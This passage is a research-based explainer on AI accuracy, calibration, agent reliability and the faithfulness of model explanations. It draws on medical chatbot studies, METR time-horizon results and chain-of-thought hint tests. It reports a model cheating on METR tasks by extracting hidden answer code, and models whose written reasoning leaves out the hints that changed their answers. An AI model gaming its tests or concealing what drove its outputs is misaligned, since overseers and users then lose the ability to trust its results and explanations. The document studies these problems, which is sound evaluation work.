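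*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, judges truth only by what the source documents contain. In that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper does define errors as falsehoods, but its proofs assume that the training text contains none. Real training text often includes outdated information, such as old timetables. A chatbot that gives a closed museum's opening hours may be repeating its sources accurately, and learning to admit ignorance would not help, because nothing in those sources suggests doubt. Such errors don't refute the proofs, which give only a minimum error rate, but the proofs leave them out, and travellers often meet them.

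OpenAI responded to the study by Bean and colleagues by citing internal data showing that many of its newer models were far less likely to hallucinate or make errors in potentially urgent situations, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. That may well be true, but OpenAI's comparison of its own models doesn't include an error rate that a patient could use. A published rate would also need a stated denominator. If a model declines 40 questions out of 100 and gets six of the other 60 wrong, its hallucination rate is 6% of questions or 10% of answers.

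### Equal accuracy, unequal warning

A model need not choose between a flat answer and silence. It can give an answer with a probability attached, and people can then test those probabilities for calibration, just as the hospital should test its risk estimates. In symbols, a model is calibrated if, for every probability p,

P(answer is correct | stated probability is p) = p.

The Brier score measures how close the stated probabilities come to the results. For N answers,

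Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better. Squaring the difference makes a confident mistake expensive: a wrong answer given with 80% confidence adds 0.64 to the sum, and one given with 20% confidence adds only 0.04.

Suppose that two chatbots give the traveller the same ten answers about Lisbon, of which five are right, but attach different probabilities to them.

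| Answers | Result | Chatbot A's probability | A's squared error, each | Chatbot B's probability | B's squared error, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 5 | Wrong | 80% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 6 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 7 to 10 | Wrong | 80% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.34 | | 0.16 |

Both chatbots are 50% accurate, but with chatbot B the traveller can catch four of the five mistakes by looking up the five answers marked 20%. With chatbot A, she has no reason to check one answer before another, and she would probably check none, since 80% sounds quite good.

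She needs probabilities that match how often the answers are right and are also generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A third chatbot that attached 50% to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers are right, but the probabilities wouldn't help her tell which half. Its Brier score would be 0.25, between those of the other two.

Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to establish that a model is calibrated. If each of chatbot B's five 80% answers had only a 50% chance of being right, it would still get at least four of them right about 19% of the time.

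There is some evidence that language models start out with usable probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before further training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards preferred outputs. They warn that models may lose this calibration in later training, and the public uses the later version. Chatbots also usually answer in prose without numbers, so people judge by the tone. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Tone is a poor guide because a hallucination is by definition as fluent as a true answer.

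### Whose accuracy?

So far this section has covered only the model's accuracy. But a patient at home decides what to type, rather than submitting a doctor's carefully written case, then reads the reply and decides what to do. Mistakes can happen at each step. Bean and colleagues set out to measure the accuracy of the whole process.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searched the internet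 before answering. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with the share of participant conversations in which each model mentioned a relevant condition.

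| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The study's abstract says only that people using the models were "no better than the control group", which omits that they were worse at naming conditions.

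The middle column of the table helps show where the failures occurred. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when tested alone, but did so only about two-thirds of the time in conversation, presumably because people had not told them enough. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. Even when a model named a relevant condition, the person's final answer omitted it about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were not very good at picking the correct ones.

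Newsmax's *Study* (2026) describes two people who reported the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to a chatbot in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but it told the other, who wrote of a "terrible" headache, to lie down in a dark room. The difference in wording may have changed the advice, but one pair of conversations is not enough to show that, because a model can also give different replies to identical messages.

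The study is limited because its participants were not ill, and somebody with a real headache might describe it better or worse than somebody reading about one. The scoring rule also counted an answer as correct if any of the listed conditions was relevant, with no deduction for irrelevant ones. This favours longer lists and could inflate the scores of models tested alone. It matters less for the comparison between people with and without chatbots, because both groups worked on the same scenarios under the same rule.

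The models were also old by the time the study appeared in February 2026. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the OpenAI model they tested has since been withdrawn. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether the people using them would also do better. Their results support this caution. When they gave the three models medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, in several cases a model scored over 80% where people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and found different scenarios hard.

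### Health chatbots in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (triage). They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department at once.

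The 64 responses came from only two medical situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, so the results do not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. When the researchers tested stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot gave sufficiently urgent advice in all 128 responses. They found a serious weakness in cases where the danger depends on how the illness is developing. In the asthma case, the chatbot mentioned an early sign of failing breathing in its explanation and then gave reasons to discount it.

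According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use, because the service is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. The test had required a single-letter answer and forbidden clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined this objection using the basic versions of the four written emergency cases behind the 52% figure. They tested six other models, since ChatGPT Health was not available where they work. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses in the original exam format, 50% when they replied in free text to a message written as a patient might write it, and 21% when they answered the same message with a single letter.

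Using natural conversation therefore did not fix the models' low scores. But every free-text failure was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the four-point scale counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also included advice to check something and go to hospital if it got worse. The danger of that advice depends on whether the patient checks, which a test without patients cannot measure.

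Newer models do not clearly solve the problem. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times on each of 45 cases. The best model was right 74% of the time, and they saw no overall improvement in newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers more recent systems on respiratory questions. Among 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are lower than the 52% for ChatGPT Health, but the cases were different, so the comparison does not show a trend.

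One of the Oxford researchers, a general practitioner writing in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, answers the complaint about old models by saying that triage studies of newer ones suggest the same problems remain. The triage tests described here only partly answer that complaint. They show that newer models still make mistakes on written cases, but because no members of the public took part, they don't show whether people talking to a model still fail to get most of its knowledge. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly criticizes medical evaluations of models in general for usually starting with a case that somebody has already put into words. Patients often have trouble before that, when working out what is worth mentioning.

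Software can apparently help with that stage. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of an AI platform on which patients assess their own symptoms. Patients were less uncertain after using it and made more appropriate use of health services. Symptom checkers often take people through set questions, so this result may not carry over to a chatbot that relies on the user to decide what matters. It does suggest that the poor results in the Oxford study were due to those chatbots and how people used them, rather than to a general problem with patients using computers.

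### What an accuracy figure supports

An accuracy figure applies to a particular set of questions, grading method, version of the system and person operating it. Suppose a chatbot got 90% of museum opening hours right in a test last month, graded against the museums' own websites. A traveller can reasonably expect about one in ten of the opening hours it gives her to be wrong, as long as her museums resemble those in the test. She should expect more errors if the test covered famous museums and she prefers small private ones, because models are more likely to get a fact wrong if it seldom appears in their training text.

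She also needs to know how many different illnesses the test covered. Sixty-four responses about two illnesses provide much less information about emergencies in general than 64 responses about 64 illnesses would, no matter how often the researchers varied the patient's details.

An accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong, so calibration is worth measuring separately. It also gives every mistake the same weight. Two chatbots that are each wrong for one person in ten have the same accuracy, even if one sends healthy people to a doctor unnecessarily and the other tells seriously ill people to stay at home. Unless ordinary people took part in the test, the figure estimates how accurately the model answers well-written questions. In the Oxford study, that accuracy was almost three times what people achieved when they used the model themselves.

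## Reliability: the same behaviour every time

Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks. Model A always completes the same 90 and always fails the other ten. Model B has a 90% chance of completing any task on any attempt. If the examiners run each task once, both models will score about 90%. But if they run one task five times, A will get it right every time or never, while B has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting it right every time.

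The two models are equally accurate but differ in reliability, which means dependable behaviour across repeated runs, under changed conditions and over time. A hospital would usually prefer model A. If the ten tasks that A fails have something in common, such as a missing blood test, staff can learn to send those records to a doctor. They can't do this with B, because it might fail on any record.

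B has one advantage over A when the task is to give a yes-or-no label. The hospital could run B five times and take the majority answer, which would be right 99.1% of the time. Voting would not help A, which would give the same ten wrong answers in every run. It helps B only if its errors are independent from run to run and somebody can compare the answers before any action is taken, such as booking a non-refundable hotel.

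### Four parts of reliability

Engineers normally define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without breaking down, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by searching the web, running code or changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that agents do not yet fit the engineering definition. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests it will receive, and its working conditions shift as websites and software change.

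They therefore measure four aspects of behaviour that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries already look for.

| Dimension | Question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when someone repeats the task? | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when the wording, data formats or tools change? | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
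| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail? | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

The consistency formula starts from the variance of a result that is either a success or a failure, which is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when a task succeeds half the time. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

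1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

Model A scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 on every task, and model B scores 0.8², or 0.64. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the score is meant to measure something other than accuracy. A consistency score is therefore of little use without an accuracy score beside it.

Consistency also includes how similar the agent's steps are from run to run and how much its use of time and money varies. The study has twelve measures in all. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

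The safety formula can also give the same score to agents that fail in different ways. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, always with the maximum severity of 1, scores 0.98. So does an agent that breaks a rule in 8% of tasks, always with a low severity of 0.25. Most people would rather have the second agent handle their bank account, so it helps that the study also reports frequency and severity separately.

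### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

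They ran each task five times. They also had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each instruction in five ways that kept the meaning but imitated real typing, with abbreviations, missing capitals and minor typos. They made tools fail at random, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

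Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, so an agent that had solved a task often failed it on another attempt. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of steps each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem.

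The clearest improvements were in calibration and safety. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, gave confidence figures closer to their actual success rates. They also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But better calibration did not reliably bring better discrimination, which is how well the confidence figures separate successes from failures. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some recent models.

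In the robustness tests, most models continued to perform well when tools broke or data formats changed, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when only the wording of the question changed. One explanation is that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so if it slightly misreads a request, it often takes the same action it would have taken anyway. On GAIA, a similar misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

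The test of broken tools may also have been easy. It triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but the published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If the experiments ran this way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) left the agent with an error to handle. Near-perfect scores on such a test are weak evidence that an agent would cope when a hospital's laboratory system is down for an hour.

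Chance also makes models look more consistent than they are when each task is run only five times. Model B, whose true score is 0.64, would average 0.71. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan described results for 14 models and gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Readers later found a mistake in a draft's consistency calculation, so the conference version is the safer source. It supports the same broad conclusion.

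Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Some of the variation may also have come from outside the models, since web pages can change between runs and the airline customers were simulated. Users would encounter that kind of variation too, but developers couldn't remove it by improving the model.

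### Would a more capable model be reliable anyway?

Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in different ways, as A and B do, so making a model more accurate does not guarantee that it will be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

However, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because accuracy raises the lowest possible consistency score well before it reaches 100%. If a model's average accuracy is a, its consistency score is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy (as with model B), 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. So at high accuracy the outcome measure is not fully independent of capability, and two models' consistency scores can differ less and less.

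The minimum applies only to the tasks and conditions in the test, so a model that answers every question correctly in its original wording could still fail when someone rephrases one. A small failure rate can also produce many failures. A hospital that runs 1,000 records a day through a model with 99% accuracy gets about ten wrong results daily, and it still matters whether staff can tell in advance which records the model will get wrong.

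In their post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working on its own where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue. They offer this range as their view, without deriving it. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, which would make progress slow. They concede that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the trend they measured continued in a straight line, but they doubt that it will.

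Consistency is not always desirable. A traveller who asks for ideas for a second weekend in Lisbon would be annoyed to get the same itinerary as for the first. But a museum's opening hours should be the same in both answers, unless the museum has changed them. A hospital has no similar use for variety in a risk estimate.

### Why a model can vary at temperature zero

When a model draws its next word, a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable words, and at zero the program always takes the top one. One might then expect the same input to produce the same output. On a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and serves many customers at once, it often does not. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could and still found variation. (Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did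 not let them change the setting, so random draws may account for some of the variation in those models.)

One cause is rounding. Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then the 100, it gets 101. Computers keep more figures, but the order of addition can still change the last one, and a language model does an enormous number of additions to produce each word.

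The provider's computers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can depend on how busy the computers are, and it can affect how the chips divide up the work and the order in which they combine the results. The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which word ranks highest. But when two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and all the text after that word may differ too.

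The hospital's model could write "12%" when a nurse first submits a record and "15%" when she submits it again. If the provider shares the model's word probabilities, the hospital can reduce this problem by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of asking for a written number. A tiny rounding difference then normally changes the estimate only slightly.

Even complete control over rounding would make the model repeat its answer only when the text is exactly the same. If one nurse writes "short of breath" and another writes "dyspnoea", the medical term for it, the model receives two different inputs. The hospital has to test such changes in wording separately, as Rabanser and colleagues did by rewording their instructions.

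### How the required success rate changes a claim

Claims about what AI can do often leave out the required success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Task length here means the time a person takes, and the model may be much faster.

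METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon is much shorter. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts it at "over three hours", while Ramez Naam, a critic of such charts, puts it at four. The same test results can therefore support a claim that the model can do two days' work or only a morning's, depending on the success rate required.

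Requiring a higher success rate would shorten the horizon further. In METR's model, each fourfold increase in the odds of success shortens the horizon by a constant factor. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and, on the three-hour figure, cuts the horizon from 16 hours to three. At 99%, or odds of 99:1, the horizon would be under four minutes, though this figure is extrapolated from the curve. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

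In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not address reliable performance. METR replies to this kind of concern that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart suggested, a fivefold gap is less than a year of progress. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer planning ahead, but a user has to work with the current model. Individual models can also depart from the trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models.

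A horizon also does not show whether a model resembles A or B. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So GPT-5 behaved like model A on about two-thirds of these tasks.

The figures are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though METR could not rule out anything from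 no change to a 50% increase. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

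Newer figures from inside companies are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing code that runs the models. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

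Naam adjusted his OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that this choice may have changed as the models improved. METR times people who are new to a task, and they take longer than the company's staff would. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable, but both show that a task length means little without a success rate and a description of the work.

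### What it costs to prove reliability

Suppose the hospital runs a model 300 times and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the hospital would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1%.

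If an agent completes a task five times out of five, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45%, according to the exact formula for small numbers. Five runs can show that a model is inconsistent, and averaging over many tasks makes them more informative, but they can't establish that the model is dependable on any one task.

The table compares what different claims would require with the engineering targets that Rabanser and colleagues cite. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues give a limit of 1 in 100,000 for Safety Integrity Level 4 (SIL 4), the strictest level in IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shut-off, the standard sets a range from 1 failure in 100,000 demands to 1 in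 10,000, so their figure is the strict end of that range.

| Claim | Maximum failure rate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% success | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 99.9% success | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4, upper end | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 |
| SIL 4, lower end, or 99.999% success | 1 in 100,000 demands | 300,000 |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

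If a doctor needs five minutes to check each answer, 300 trials take 25 hours and 300,000 take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would take over 340 years to complete three billion flight hours.

Aviation engineers therefore cannot rely on trial flights alone. They also require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, analyse how each part can fail, and combine the probabilities. If two independent systems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This reasoning is hard to apply to language models. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents often share training data and tend to fail on the same things, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. Shared failures also limit how much voting can achieve.

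The trials also have to be independent and representative. Running 30 patients' records ten times each does not give 300 independent trials, and 300 trials without a failure on ordinary records do not support a 1% limit for patients with rare conditions.

The hospital must also define a failure before it starts counting. One patient's outcome cannot show that the model failed, but the hospital could count a failure whenever the model gives no number, or when its estimate changes by more than two percentage points after the same record is submitted again. A computer can check both automatically, which makes 300,000 trials much more practical. The trials would still show only that the estimates are stable, since a model that gave every patient 10% would pass.

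### When the model changes

These calculations assume that the model in use is the one people tested. Rabanser and colleagues point out that providers update their models frequently, and that an update can change reliability in ways that measuring accuracy does not reveal. Even a small change to the instructions a company adds to every conversation can affect behaviour. A traveller who uses the same chatbot in March and May may not know that the model behind it has changed.

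An update could leave model A's accuracy at 90% but change which ten tasks it fails. The hospital would keep sending records with a missing blood test to a doctor, although the model could now handle them, and would trust the model with ten others it now gets wrong.

The hospital can ask the provider for a fixed version and for notice of any change. This only postpones the problem, because providers eventually withdraw old versions, as OpenAI did with the model in the Oxford study of health advice. The hospital then has to repeat its tests, and a short test may miss failures. If the new version fails 2% of the time, it has a 55% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. With 300 trials, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

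## Explanation: convincing reasons and true ones

A model can be accurate and consistent and still give its users no way to tell what an answer is based on. Suppose the hospital's model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 30%, and when a doctor asks why, it replies that the patient's temperature and heart rate are rising. This is a good reason to worry, and the doctor may find it convincing. But the estimate might instead have come from a line in the record showing that a colleague has already ordered antibiotics. In that case the estimate mostly reflects the colleague's suspicion, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will count the same suspicion twice.

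An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. The one in this example is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the model correctly replied that it had raised the estimate because of the patient's bed number, nobody would find the reason convincing, but the hospital would learn of a serious fault.

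### Who needs which explanation

When a chatbot explains an answer, it usually gives supporting details. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such details describe why the answer is correct, which may differ from why the model produced it. A traveller can often ignore the difference, because if the chatbot links to a museum's website, she can check the opening hours there in a minute.

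A doctor wants to know which findings affected the estimate, because she may know something about them that wasn't in the model's input. If the explanation says that a high heart rate raised the estimate, and she knows that the sensor was loose, she can lower the estimate. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the findings that actually affected the estimate. If the heart rate made no difference, she will be correcting for an error that wasn't there.

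If a hospital sends a patient home because his estimated risk is only 3%, he needs to know what the estimate was based on before he can dispute it. If he learns that it relied on his normal temperature, he can point out that he takes steroids, which can hide a fever, and that his record doesn't mention them.

An auditor investigating a run of bad estimates needs to know what caused them, even if the explanation is too technical for any patient to follow. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, likewise expect developers, doctors and regulators to need different explanation techniques.

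### Testing written reasons with a hint

A reasoning model's written working, called its chain of thought, may not fully record how the model reached its answer. The working can affect the answer, since each new word depends on the words before it, but so can other parts of the input that the model may never mention. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that orderly, logical-looking text can also make false content more credible.

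One way to look for a hidden influence is to add one. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and it picks C. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model now picks B, the hint probably changed its answer. They then read the working. If it presents a scientific case for B and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that made the difference. The usual measure is

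faithfulness rate = switched answers whose working acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers,

where a switched answer is one that changed to the option in the hint.

In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints behind their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training with reinforcement learning made a model use such hints more, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

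Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight (downloadable) models, including DeepSeek-R1. He used 498 questions, 300 from a broad set of academic and professional subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. In about a third of the runs with the five hints that added text (10,276 runs), the models switched their answers to the option in the hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the working relied on the hint.

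| Hint | What it told the model | Switched answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

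The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Hospitals should worry most about the two lowest rates in the table, because patients' records contain many earlier assessments and opinions from senior colleagues.

However, the rates depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Young also classified the same answers with a keyword search and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. This gave 82.6% overall and raised the figure for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%, the highest of the five. One likely reason is that the keyword search counted any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument depended on him. Young did not check a sample by hand, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his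 main analysis, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap.

Chance may also have made the models look less faithful than they are. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and hosted models can change an answer even at temperature zero. If a model switched from C to B by chance, the hint didn't cause the switch, but the test would still count the model as unfaithful for not mentioning it. Running each question several times without a hint would show how often answers change by chance.

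In a rougher keyword comparison, about 87.5% of the switched answers mentioned the hint in the working, but only 28.6% mentioned it in the final reply. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that the final replies were short because he had asked for exactly one option. Either way, a user who reads only the final reply will usually not learn about the hint.

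*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who hears that a professor favours B might look at B again, find a good argument for it and choose it for that reason. If she then gives only the argument, her account is incomplete but not false. That seems right, but the omission can still mislead a doctor who reads the model's argument, because the doctor will think the model reached its view independently of the hint.

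A model that fails the hint test has therefore left something out, though it may not have invented the reasons it gave. Passing is evidence only that the model reports hints of the kind in the test. Earlier researchers, whose work Young describes, instead tested chains of thought by cutting them short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changed. They found that the effect varied greatly from task to task.

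The hospital could run its own hint test by submitting a record 20 times unchanged and 20 times with an added line saying that an earlier run gave a risk of 30%. If the line raises the model's average estimate but its explanations still mention only the temperature and heart rate, doctors should not treat those explanations as a list of what drove the estimate.

### Combining the two qualities in one score

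Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, tried to measure plausibility and faithfulness together. Their plausibility score, P, is the average of two parts. Correctness measures how closely an explanation matches an expert's in meaning and medical terms, and consistency measures how stable that match is when they repeat or reword the prompt. Their faithfulness score, F, draws on three checks:

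- A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the model under test judges whether the explanation answers them.
- The larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the researchers see whether the model under test changes its answer to match.
- The model names five essential keywords, the researchers remove them, and they see whether it now replies that it lacks the information.

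The combined score is

LExT = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)²/(2(P + F)) = 2PF/(P + F).

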